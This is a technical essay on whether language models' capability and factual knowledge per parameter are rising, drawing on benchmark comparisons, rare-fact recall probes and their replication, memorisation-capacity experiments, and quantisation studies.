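The densing law describes the densest model available at each date, meaning the one with the most benchmark skill per parameter. Many new models fall well below the trend line. Llama-3.1-405B was one of the strongest open models of 2024 but was not among the densest. Xiao and colleagues suggest that developers cannot afford to train such large models as thoroughly as small ones. For someone choosing what to run on a laptop, the densest model is the relevant one.

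But records can rise even if methods don't improve, since each additional model is another chance at an unusually good result. If models scattered around an unchanging average with a standard deviation of one doubling, the best of 50 would typically be about twice as dense as the best of 5. The first version of the law covers a rise in density from below 0.1 to about 3, or roughly five doublings, so having more models could account for perhaps one of them. The line's close fit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a series of records never falls, and a rising line will usually fit it well.

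### Longer training

Much of the gain in density came from training small models on far more text. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise largely to more and better training data, and note that Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion.

The law fitted in *MiniCPM* allows a rough estimate of how much the extra text contributed. It is based on models with up to 2 billion parameters, for which the best number of training tokens for a given amount of computation was on average 192 times the number of parameters. By that law, a 2.4-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would match one ten times its size trained on 1 trillion. With the ratio of 20 that DeepMind researchers found in 2022, it would match one only about three times its size. Both estimates extrapolate well past the measured range, but together they suggest that longer training produced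 between a third and two thirds of the first version's growth in density, counted in doublings.

The owner of a phone still benefits, getting a better model in the same memory without paying for the training. But this affects how long the trend can last. The largest training sets in these reports grew about tenfold between Llama-1 in early 2023 and Llama-3 in April 2024, but only 2.4-fold in the following year, to the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen3, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Each doubling of the training text also reduces the loss by less than the one before.

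Because D₀ is fixed at 1 trillion tokens, no reference model, however large, can get its loss below b·D₀^(−β). As newer models approach that limit, small improvements in loss produce enormous effective sizes, and for models below it the formula gives no effective size. Xiao and colleagues would then have to train new reference models on more text, which would change every density.

### Test questions in the training data

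Xiao and colleagues rate only base models because instruction-training data may contain questions like those in the benchmarks. They acknowledge that this precaution is incomplete, since many developers now add such data during pretraining, and leave the problem to future work.

Changing the training data can raise a model's benchmark scores substantially without adding parameters. *MiniCPM* compares two versions of a 2.4-billion-parameter model that differed only in the last phase of pretraining. One continued with ordinary text, while the other also received high-quality text and examples of instructions with answers, including school exercises and programming problems. Both then went through the same instruction training. The second version scored 50.9 on MMLU against 44.6 for the first, and 42.3 on GSM8K against 27.7. On MATH the two were nearly equal, at 5.4 and 5.1.

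Both versions had the same number of parameters, so the whole difference appears as higher density. The difference does not prove that the model memorised test questions, because practice on school problems may improve its arithmetic in general. The tiny change on MATH suggests that the benefit was uneven. A smaller model in the same experiment gained much less on MMLU, and its GSM8K score fell. The experiment shows that changing the data late in training can raise a score by half without any change in the model's size or design.

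Xiao and colleagues plan to use newly written tests, which would be a better safeguard than leaving out instruction-tuned models. They accept that evaluators must replace the tests regularly, because models soon reach top scores on the old ones.

### Reasoning models and compressed models

Since late 2024, developers have improved models greatly by training them to reason at length before answering. Xiao and colleagues exclude these models and test only with basic prompts. Reasoning can raise scores without adding parameters, so the law probably understates how fast the models people use have improved at mathematics and programming.

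However, a parameter count leaves out the memory and time that reasoning takes. In Qwen3.6 27B, ten thousand tokens of reasoning add about 0.66 GB of KV cache and take four and a half minutes at 37 tokens a second. For reasoning models, the paper suggests a different ratio, which divides the arithmetic a reference model would need to give equally good answers by the arithmetic actually used. That would be a sensible measure of compute efficiency, but a measure of memory efficiency would still have to count both parameters and cache.

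The law is also of little help in predicting what happens when developers shrink an existing model. Xiao and colleagues looked at five small models made from larger ones by pruning (removing the less important parts) or distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one). Three were versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and two came from Gemma-2-27B. Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its parent. This is surprising, because pruning should remove the parameters that contribute least. The researchers suspect that developers did not train the smaller models for long enough afterwards.

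Five models are too few for a general rule, and distillation has since become more important. *Qwen3 Technical Report* reports that using Alibaba's largest models to teach its small ones to reason worked much better than reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and took less compute. Those gains came after pretraining, so a measure restricted to base models would miss them too.

### Same-size comparisons on newer tests

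Comparing successive models of the same size avoids the reference curve, and early comparisons showed large gains. Qwen1.5-1.8B and its successor Qwen2-1.5B, released about four months apart in 2024, both have 1.2 billion parameters apart from embeddings. *Qwen2 Technical Report* shows scores rising from 46.8 to 56.5 on MMLU and from 10.1 to 21.7 on MATH. Later that year, according to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), a model with 0.5 billion parameters beat Google's Gemma2-2.6B, released seven weeks earlier, on various mathematics and programming tests.

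The next generation can be compared more carefully because Alibaba tested the old and new base models with the same procedure. *Qwen3 Technical Report* finds that Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters perform about as well as Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion. The size needed for similar performance fell by a factor of 1.75 to 2.3 in just over seven months, or one halving every six to nine months. The densing law predicts a fourfold reduction over that time. The new models were better than their larger predecessors in science, programming and reasoning, so the size needed for a given level of those skills fell faster.

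How much higher depends on the test. The 32-billion-parameter models of both generations can be compared with the older 72-billion one. The last column uses the gain from 32 to 72 billion in the old generation as a yardstick for the gain between generations, on the crude assumption that scores rise by equal steps each time a model doubles in size:

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | Implied doubling time of density |
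|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.3 | 83.6 | 86.1 | 4.9 years |
| MATH | 57.7 | 61.6 | 62.1 | 7 months |
| BBH | 84.5 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 3.9 months |
| SuperGPQA | 33.6 | 39.8 | 36.2 | 2.7 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 55.1 | 65.5 | 58.1 | 1.8 months |

SuperGPQA is a set of graduate-level questions from many fields, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU that requires more reasoning. For the same two models, the implied doubling time ranges from under two months to nearly five years, depending on the benchmark. The shortest figures are the least reliable because they depend on extrapolating far beyond the 72-billion-parameter model. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the older 72-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 32-billion-parameter one, so no effective size can be calculated.

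MMLU scores have risen slowly partly because they are already close to the maximum. MMLU also depends heavily on knowledge, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that newer models recall no more rare facts than older models of the same size. Averaging several tests hides the difference between progress in knowledge and progress in reasoning, so the resulting density depends on how many of the tests measure each.

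Comparisons between developers can give faster rates. *Qwen3 Technical Report* shows that Qwen3's largest base model, with 235 billion parameters, beat DeepSeek-V3's base model, with 671 billion, on 14 of 15 benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3 was four months older, so total parameters, and the memory needed to hold them, halved about every 12 weeks. Both are mixture-of-experts models, and their active parameters, which determine the arithmetic per token, fell more slowly, from 37 billion to 22 billion, a halving every five and a half months.

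Tests written after a model's release are the best protection against leaked questions. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 models more than 8,500 questions about what people in short stories know, want and feel. Qwen2.5-7B, from September 2024, did better than Mixtral 8x7B, which was nine months older and had six times as many total parameters. That implies density doubled at least once every 3.5 months, which is the rate in the journal article. But Mixtral uses only 13 billion parameters for each token, and on that count the minimum rate is one doubling a year. Qwen2.5-7B also beat Llama-2-13B, a dense model from July 2023, which requires only one doubling every 18 months. These are minimum rates, so they are compatible with the densing law but don't confirm it. The questions were new, but many were based on classic psychological experiments that were probably described in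 the models' training data.

*AssayBench* (De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), from the biotechnology company Genentech, tests a more specialised skill, predicting which genes would matter most in 1,920 sets of results from gene-editing experiments. Among Qwen models with about 8 billion parameters, later generations generally did better. The researchers take this as some evidence of a better grasp of biology, but say that broader training data or memorisation could also explain it. Most of the experiments were already public, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro did better on the more frequently cited ones. Its score fell from 0.157 to 0.111, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, on 19 experiments published after September 2025.

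## Rare facts per parameter across released models

Better training can improve a skill such as arithmetic without giving a model more to store, because a model that has learned how to carry digits can add any two numbers. An isolated fact, such as the year a particular small town was founded, can't be inferred from the rest of the training text, so the model has to store it. If every year from 1800 to 2020 is equally likely, specifying the right one takes nearly 8 bits, however good the training method. Capability density might therefore double every few months on tests of reasoning while the number of rare facts per parameter hardly changes.

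Bojie Li, chief scientist of the AI company Pine AI, tested this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (April 2026, since revised). Li mainly wanted to estimate the sizes of closed models, whose developers keep the parameter counts secret. Storing a given number of facts takes a minimum number of parameters (experiments in *Physics of Language Models* put the limit at 2 bits per parameter), so the obscure facts a model can recall give a rough idea of its size. The same data show whether newer models recall more than older ones of the same size.

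### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li's test has 1,400 short questions in seven tiers of 200. Li sorted them with six models of increasing size, from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs in the fourth tier, for example, if a model with 235 billion parameters answered it correctly and one with 32 billion did not. The seventh tier holds the questions that all six got wrong. The easier questions came mostly from another language model. The questions in the top three tiers all came from Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia, or from catalogues of computer science papers.

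A model's overall score is the average of its scores in the seven tiers. Li's results for three open models show where size matters:

| Tier | Example | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | DeepSeek-V3 (671B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| 3 | Year of the Battle of Hastings | 26% | 64% | 96% |
| 4 | Research field of Peter Druschel | 7% | 36% | 89% |
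| 5 | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 6% | 15% | 64% |
| 6 | Research field of Jeffrey Helt | 3% | 6% | 23% |
| 7 | Country of Tadekho Hill | 13% | 8% | 10% |

Common knowledge fits in a small model, and nearly all the differences between models are in the middle tiers. The scores in the last row are probably mostly luck, since a model can sometimes guess which country a mountain is in.

Across 93 open models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of the parameter count accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in overall score. When Li left out one model at a time and estimated its size from its score, the typical error was a factor of 1.5.

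### The predicted and the observed trend

To look for a trend over time, Li fitted

score = β₀ + β₁·log₁₀(N) + β₂·t

where N is the number of parameters and t the release date in months. Without the date term, β₁ was 0.1494, so a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 15 percentage points higher.

The densing law implies a value for β₂. If density doubles every T months, a model released T months after another of the same size should perform as if it had twice as many parameters. Its score should then be higher by β₁·log₁₀(2), which is a monthly rise of

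β₂ = β₁·log₁₀(2) ÷ T = 0.1494 × 0.3010 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 0.0129

or 1.3 percentage points. For 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a rise of 0.0013 a month, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033. Over the whole period, the densing law predicts a gain of about 42 points at constant size. The fitted trend gives 4.

The first version of the paper covered 96 models and found a change of −0.0010 a month, with an interval from −0.0031 to +0.0008, against a predicted rise of 0.0117. The revised estimate is positive, but both estimates are close to zero and far below the prediction.

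Li concludes that small recent models contain no more factual knowledge than older ones of the same size, but growth at the pace of Moore's law, which would need a monthly rise of only 0.0018, is also well within the interval. Inverting the formula, with the slope of 0.1445 from the fit that includes dates, converts a monthly rise into a doubling time. The central estimate of 0.0013 gives one doubling every 33 months, and the upper limit of 0.0033 gives one every 13 months. When Li left out the six models with fewer than a billion parameters, the estimate rose to 0.0020, or a doubling roughly every 22 months, though this was still not clearly different from zero.

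The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the 100 entries include some models that Li tested twice, with and without reasoning, and many from the same families. These data rule out a doubling every three and a half months for rare facts, but are consistent with both no growth and growth at the pace of Moore's law.

Before adjusting for size, newer models recall more rare facts, with scores rising by almost a percentage point a month. Nearly all of that rise disappears when the fit includes parameter count, because the newer models in the sample were larger.

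### The same method on other tests

A flat trend would mean little if the method could not detect a rising one. Li therefore repeated the analysis with scores that developers had published for four well-known tests:

| Test | Models | Variation explained by size (R²) | Change per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | 93 | 0.910 | +0.09 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.904 | +0.03 points |
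| MMLU | 30 | 0.705 | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.689 | +0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 0.520 | +1.99 points |

At a fixed model size, scores rose faster on tests that depend more on reasoning, and size alone explained less of those scores. On GPQA Diamond, models of a given size gained about 24 points a year. MMLU, which mixes knowledge and reasoning, falls between the factual tests and the harder reasoning tests, as expected if only the reasoning part improved. SimpleQA is the only purely factual test in the comparison besides Li's questions, and its ten models are too few to say much about its trend. The contrast between Li's questions and GPQA Diamond is probably too large for differences in how developers run their tests to explain it.

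### The replication

A coding agent did most of the programming and writing for Li's paper, under Li's direction. Lawrence Chan and a co-author who signed as Benjamin reran Li's code and found serious problems, especially in the estimates for closed models. They described the problems in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Many of the hard questions had more than one correct answer. Of the 345 questions about computer scientists, 86 concerned names shared by at least two researchers with a reasonable number of citations. Of the 557 Wikidata questions, 45 used a name that belonged to several things. For one of these, which asked what country Cape Simpson is in, the only accepted answer was Greenland, though Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson.

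The scoring also differed from Li's description. In the first version, a wrong answer lost a point and a refusal scored zero. Small models guess often, so their averages on the hard tiers were often negative. Li wrote that these negative averages counted in full, but the code raised them to zero. Models with fewer than a billion parameters scored about 0.05 with this floor and −0.39 without it, while those with more than 500 billion scored 0.57 with it and 0.51 without it. The floor therefore made the line relating score to size much flatter. Li estimated the size of a closed model by extending this line and finding the size that matched the model's score. On a flatter line, a small advantage in score adds a very large number of parameters to the estimate.

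Benjamin and Lawrence removed the floor and the ambiguous questions they had found, then estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about 1.5 trillion parameters, compared with Li's estimate of 9.7 trillion. They regard the gap as evidence that the method is unreliable for such models, and they don't have much confidence in their own estimate either. Li accepted the criticism. The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, leaves out 89 ambiguous questions, and gives a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

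The time trend is much less exposed to these errors because it depends only on open models whose sizes are known. Benjamin and Lawrence tested whether the flat result held under different analyses. They compared models only with others from the same developer, and then only within the same family. They removed the reasoning versions, and the open models that Li had used to sort the questions, because sorting the questions with those models distorts their scores. They also ran the analysis with and without the floor. In every case the monthly change stayed within 0.004 of zero, and the rise that the densing law predicts was too far from the result for chance to explain the difference.

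Refusals could still hide some progress. The revised scoring gives a refusal the same zero as a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B scored lower than its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, and Li's calibration rates it as equivalent to 9 billion parameters, against 17 billion for the older model. But the newer model declined to answer about 62 per cent of fourth-tier questions, against 29 per cent for the older one, so it may well have stored just as many facts. If developers have generally made models more likely to refuse, scores without a penalty for wrong answers understate how many facts the newer ones have stored. The first version of the test penalised wrong answers, which favours models that refuse more often, and it showed no rise either. Refusals alone are therefore unlikely to be hiding a trend as steep as the densing law's.

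### Is the densing law false?

Li says the result falsifies the densing law. Benjamin and Lawrence disagree. They think Xiao and colleagues never meant the law to cover the recall of rare facts, so Li has shown only that it fails there. They distrust the law for other reasons, including its very small reference models.

Their reading fits the evidence better, because Li's analysis finds rapid progress on the kinds of test that Xiao and colleagues used. Li also accepts that skill per parameter has been rising. The disagreement is mainly about how much the word "capability" covers. The densing law is wrong if "capability" means everything a model can do, but this test does not contradict the law if the word means only benchmark skill.

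The densing law also describes record-setting models, while Li's regression describes the average of all models in the sample. This difference cannot explain the result, because the same kind of average rose quickly on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

The distinction matters for forecasting what will fit on a phone. Li's slope implies that shrinking a 54 GB model to fit a phone's 6 GB by cutting parameters alone would lower its score on the factual test by about 14 percentage points (0.149 × log₁₀ 9). Better training may restore the model's mathematical ability within a year or so, but nothing in three years of released models suggests that it would restore the missing facts nearly as quickly.

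### Total parameters predict recall

If mixture-of-experts models store facts across all their experts, recall should depend on total rather than active parameters. Among 41 such models, Li found that total parameters explained 67 per cent of the variation in scores, while active parameters explained 41 per cent.

Benjamin and Lawrence think this comparison exaggerates the difference. Most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a range too narrow to explain much. The gap was much smaller in the first version of the data, where estimates of model size were typically wrong by a factor of 1.69 when based on active parameters and 1.49 when based on total parameters.

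DeepSeek-V3 is a clearer case, with a score of 69 per cent. Li's line for dense models predicts 67 per cent for a dense model with DeepSeek-V3's total parameter count (671 billion) and 48 per cent for one with its active parameter count (37 billion).

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support from a different kind of test. The researchers asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and used an automated system to check whether the works existed and had the right authors, titles and dates. Recall rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, and mixture-of-experts models again fitted the trend when the researchers counted total parameters.

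The trend over time also depends on which parameters are counted. When Li used active parameters instead of total ones, scores rose by 0.0084 a month, about two thirds of the rate that the densing law predicts. Li calls this an artefact, because newer models are more often mixtures of experts, which have many more parameters than the active count includes. That is right for a question about memory, but newer designs do give more facts per operation, which matters when compute is limited and memory is plentiful.

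### Have developers stopped training for rare facts?

A flat trend could mean that models can't store more facts per parameter, or that developers have been training them on other material. Since 2023, developers have put more mathematics, programming and reasoning exercises into training, and a model that sees a smaller share of obscure text will learn fewer obscure facts.

What a model recalls depends on its training text. Smith and colleagues fitted recall to model size and the number of scholarly works on each topic, as a stand-in for how often the topic appears in training. In 16 dense models from four families, these two quantities explained 60 per cent of the variation. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, a tenfold increase in parameters added 0.22 to 0.24 in three of the families, and topics with ten times as many publications scored about 0.08 higher on average. At the same size, Meta's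 Llama models did better than the overall trend and Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models did worse, which the researchers link to choices in training or data.

Li found something similar for individual facts. Among the most prominent places and institutions on the test, models gave the right name 73 per cent of the time but the right founding year only 47 per cent. A model seems to need enough mentions of each fact, not just of its subject. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them give its opening date.

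Some models evidently have room for more facts. Command R+ and Command A, from the Canadian company Cohere, have 104 and 111 billion parameters. Command R+ scored 47 per cent on Li's test, and Command A, released about a year later, scored 61 per cent. On Li's calibration, that gain is equivalent to an eightfold increase in size. Both models made a similar share of errors on the fourth tier, so Command A did not gain simply by guessing more. One pair proves little about the general trend, but Command R+ must have fallen well short of the number of facts a model of its size could store or reliably produce.

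Training sets have also continued to grow. If the mixture of text had stayed the same, larger sets would have contained more mentions of many rare facts, and recall should have improved unless models were already near their limit. Developers rarely publish their mixtures in enough detail to tell whether a change in content cancelled that gain. Released models alone therefore cannot show how much of the flat trend comes from a storage limit and how much from choices about data. A developer who prioritized rare facts could probably raise recall at a given size at least once, but is unlikely to keep doubling it every few months, because each independent fact takes up a minimum number of bits.

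A further complication is that a model may store a fact and still fail to produce it. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) reports a Google Research study of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers had it continue a passage like the one where the fact would normally appear, without the answer. They then asked it ordinary questions about the same fact.

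By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not directly recall 26 to 34 per cent. When the models reasoned before answering, that share fell to 11 or 12 per cent. Rare facts were almost as likely to be stored as popular ones but were much harder to recall. Some of what looks like a storage limit may therefore be a recall problem, which better training could reduce without adding parameters.

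This applies more to the largest models than to those that fit on a phone. Calderon and Yona found that smaller Gemma 3 models had failed to store far more of the facts than larger ones had. Wikipedia is also among the most heavily used sources of training text, and many of Li's hardest questions are about people and places that few documents mention. Reasoning raised scores on Li's test by only 2.3 points on average and did not raise them on the most obscure tier, as one would expect if the models had never stored those answers.

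### Looking facts up

A model that can search the web or a local database needs less memory because it does not have to hold every fact in its parameters. By Li's slope, raising the factual score of a 27-billion-parameter model by 15 points takes ten times as many parameters, or about 120 GB of extra memory at 4 bits per parameter. Reading a 1,000-token passage that contains the answer adds only about 66 MB to the KV cache of Qwen3.6 27B. The database can stay on a disk or a remote server.

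Search makes the limit on stored facts much less important for isolated questions such as those on Li's test. It also makes skill per parameter a more useful measure of a small model than facts per parameter, since searching well and understanding the results are skills. Searching takes time, however, and web searches need a connection.

A model with access to search also has to recognise when it needs to use it. On the three hardest tiers of Li's test, Google's smaller Gemma models gave wrong answers, rather than admitting ignorance, to 89 to 97 per cent of the questions they failed. Recognising ignorance is a separate ability from knowing facts. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 difficult questions from business, law, health and other fields to 36 models without access to search. GPT-5 answered 39 per cent correctly and gave wrong answers to 81 per cent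 of the rest. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model from Anthropic, answered only 16 per cent correctly but gave wrong answers to just 26 per cent of the rest. The researchers suggest that such a model may be especially suitable for work with search tools, because it is more likely to look up an answer than to invent one.

A model still needs some stored knowledge. Jackson and colleagues point out that it has to interpret the context and abbreviations in a request before it can search for the right thing, and that more stored knowledge means fewer slow, costly searches. Their only support is one example conversation, with no measurements, so it remains unclear how many facts a small model can do without once it has a search engine.

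## Experiments on how much a parameter and a bit can hold

Controlled experiments can separate a model's storage limit from the effects of developers' choices about data, because researchers write the training text themselves and know exactly how much information it contains. They can train models of different sizes on that text and measure how many bits each one stores.

### Two bits per parameter, from invented biographies

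In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used biographies of up to 20 million fictional people. A program gave each person a name and picked a gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random. These choices, which include 200 cities and 300 universities, allow about 2 × 10¹⁴ combinations, so specifying one takes 47.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of that number). The program wrote the facts in English, choosing each sentence from 50 templates and shuffling the order, so a model could be trained on the same person's biography 1,000 times in different words.

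The researchers trained models of the GPT-2 design with 1 million to 500 million parameters, and examined only the predictions for words that carry facts. A model that gives the right university a probability of 1 in 300 knows nothing about it. One that is certain knows all 8.2 bits, and one that gives it a probability of one half is a single bit short. Over all people, the total is

bits per parameter = N × (log₂ N₀ − name loss + log₂ S₀ − fact loss) ÷ P

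where N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ the number of possible lives and P the number of parameters. The losses are the average bits per person that the model fails to predict. Even a perfect model has a name loss of log₂ N, because it can't know whose biography comes next.

The best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. If the data held no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, a model learned nearly all of it. Deep and shallow models gave the same result, as did the Llama and Mistral designs. The models could also use what they had stored: after practising questions about half of the people in the data, they could answer questions about the other half.

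Training made more difference than model design. Models trained on each person's biography only 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter. In another test, seven eighths of the text described other people, drawn from a pool so large that most of them never appeared. After 100 exposures to the useful biographies, the models stored one twentieth as much about them as they did without the other text. Marking the useful biographies with a special token cut that loss to a factor of two. Real training text contains plenty of such clutter, so a released model may hold far fewer facts than it has room for, and a developer who cleans or labels the text could improve recall without making the model larger.

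### 3.6 bits per parameter, from random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) replaced language with strings of tokens drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and a string of 64 tokens carries 704. These strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The amount memorised is the information in the strings minus the bits needed to encode them with the model's help.

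Morris and colleagues trained models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of strings until the total number of bits each model stored stopped rising. One model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at 25 million bits, the content of about 36,000 strings. Across sizes, models trained with 16-bit numbers stored an average of 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Those trained with 32-bit numbers stored 3.8, so doubling the memory for each parameter added only 9 per cent to what it stored. The researchers call their figures lower bounds, since training may not find the best possible parameters.

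Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits probably comes from the amount of training. Based on the paper's settings, the 6.9-million-parameter model was trained on each of its 36,000 strings more than 50,000 times, compared with 1,000 exposures for the biographies. A biography model also has to use some of its capacity for English. Capacity also depends on the task. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used nearly the same method on very small models trained to memorise a random label for each short input, and found only 0.785 bits per parameter. The capacity of a parameter is therefore not a universal constant, though storage grew roughly in proportion to model size in all three experiments.

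*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) disputes that proportionality. It finds that the width a model needs to memorise N facts grows only as the logarithm of N, and argues that earlier studies trained too little and tried too few settings to reach full capacity. If so, the estimates of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter are too low. But for independent facts, logarithmic growth can't continue indefinitely unless another part of the model, such as its table of tokens, grows with the number of facts.

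### The ceiling on facts per gigabyte

The reason is a counting argument, which *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) states as a proof. A model with W parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) different settings. If it must be able to store any possible set of K facts, each with V possible answers, it needs a separate setting for each of the V^K sets. Therefore

K × log₂ V ≤ b × W

The left side is the information in the facts and the right side is the size of the memory. A gigabyte has 8 billion bits, so it can hold at most 8 billion bits of independent facts, regardless of the model's design or how long it is trained.

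The measured capacities show how much room is left:

| Storage per parameter | Facts per parameter | Parameters per GB | Facts per GB | Possible further growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2 bits | 0.5 billion | 1.0 billion bits | 8 times |
| 16 bits | 3.6 bits | 0.5 billion | 1.8 billion bits | 4.4 times |
| 8 bits | 2 bits | 1 billion | 2.0 billion bits | 4 times |
| 4 bits, rounded after training | 0.7 bits | 2 billion | 1.4 billion bits | 5.7 times |
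| 4 bits, if nothing were lost | 2 bits | 2 billion | 4.0 billion bits | 2 times |

The 8-bit and 0.7-bit figures come from Allen-Zhu and Li, who rounded their trained models to fewer bits. Rounding to 8 bits lost almost nothing, but rounding to 4 bits lost so much that a gigabyte held fewer facts than at 8 bits. They suggest that good 4-bit models may need rounding during training.

Starting from 16-bit parameters that each store 2 bits of facts, facts per gigabyte can double three times at most. This would take six years at the pace of Moore's law, or less than a year at one doubling every three and a half months. A 4-bit model that still stored 2 bits of facts per parameter would have one doubling left. Real models will stop short of the limit because some of those bits must also hold grammar and skills.

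The limit still leaves plenty of room for common knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits, which would fit in 1.75 GB at the limit, or in a 7-billion-parameter model at 2 bits per parameter. But storing obscure facts as well takes far more room. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all of Wikidata in 100 passes.

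### How quantisation works

Quantisation is the most direct way to approach the ceiling. A program splits the parameters into small blocks, often of 64 or 128. In a simple 4-bit format, it finds the largest value in each block, ignoring signs, and divides it by 7 to get the block's scale. It then divides every parameter in the block by the scale and rounds the result to a whole number between −7 and 7. If a block contains 0.31, −0.12, 0.04 and −0.70, the scale is 0.1 and the stored numbers are 3, −1, 0 and −7. To run the model, the computer multiplies the stored numbers by the scale and gets 0.3, −0.1, 0 and −0.7.

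Saving memory this way introduces small errors. An unusually large parameter makes them worse because it stretches the scale shared by its block, so the other parameters in the block are rounded towards zero. Smaller blocks limit the damage but need more scales. *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes using a 16-bit scale for every 64 parameters, which brings a 4-bit format to 4.25 bits per parameter.

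*ThinkBit* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) found that popular copies of two Qwen3 models labelled "2-bit" use between 2.4 and 3.6 bits per parameter. Comparisons of compressed models should therefore use the size of the whole file.

Developers can round a model's parameters after training, which takes little compute, or during it. In quantisation-aware training, the model makes its predictions with rounded parameters while the training program adjusts an unrounded copy, so the model learns to compensate for the rounding errors. This makes a large difference at very low precision. In *Beyond 4 bits* (2026), rounding Qwen3-8B to 2 bits after training lowered its score on the HumanEval programming test from 64.0 to 7.9 with the better of two methods. Sukthanker and Cameron trained the same model further with rounding, and it scored 47.0 at 2.03 bits.

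### Why heavily trained models lose more

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small models and rounded them to various precisions afterwards. The added loss (the increase in prediction error) followed

added loss = C × (D^γ₁ ÷ N^γ₂) × e^(−bits ÷ γ₃)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, and C and the γs are fitted constants. The damage grows exponentially as bits are removed. Because γ₁ and γ₂ are similar, it also grows with the number of training tokens per parameter. The researchers suggest that longer training packs more information into each parameter, so the same rounding error destroys more of it. Past a certain point, extra training makes the rounded model worse.

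The gains from better models and fewer bits may not fully multiply. Much of the rise in capability density came from training small models on far more text, and those models should degrade most from rounding. Llama-3-8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, and Qwen3-8B on more than 4,000.

The cause may be easier to fix than the formula implies. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) found that the error from compressing open models jumped when developers lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) towards the end of training, regardless of the amount of data. Averaging the parameters of several training runs reduced the error. If the paper is right, developers can train for longer and still get models that compress well, provided they choose the learning-rate schedule with compression in mind.

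### More parameters or more bits?

Someone with a fixed amount of memory can fill it with a few precise parameters or many crude ones. Both Kumar and colleagues and Maskey and colleagues describe the trade with an effective parameter count, here meaning the number of full-precision parameters that would give the same loss:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−bits ÷ γ))

Maskey and colleagues fitted this to models with 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters that trained with rounding switched on. For their best format, which places the permitted values where parameters are most common, γ was 3.32. Dividing by the memory used gives the effective parameters per gigabyte:

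| Bits per parameter | Share of capacity kept | Effective parameters per GB | Gain over 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99% | 0.50 billion | – |
| 8.25 | 92% | 0.89 billion | 1.8 times |
| 4.25 | 72% | 1.36 billion | 2.7 times |
| 2.25 | 49% | 1.75 billion | 3.5 times |
| 1.25 | 31% | 2.01 billion | 4.0 times |

A gigabyte holds almost 13 times as many parameters at 1.25 bits each as at 16 bits, but each parameter contributes less, so the net gain is about fourfold, or two doublings. More than half of that gain is already available at 4 bits. Even if the bits per parameter shrank towards zero, the formula would limit the gain to 4.9-fold.

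The team then trained three models that each take up about 7.8 GB, on the same 150 billion tokens:

| Test | 4B at 16 bits | 12B at 4 bits | 31B at 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| GSM8K | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 15.2 | 18.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 51.2 | 63.5 | 62.7 |

The results fit the formula well. The 4-bit model is much better than the 16-bit one. The 1-bit model is slightly better than the 4-bit one on some tests and slightly worse on others. It also took about eight times as much computation to train as the 16-bit model, and it generates text more slowly, at 61 tokens a second against 89.

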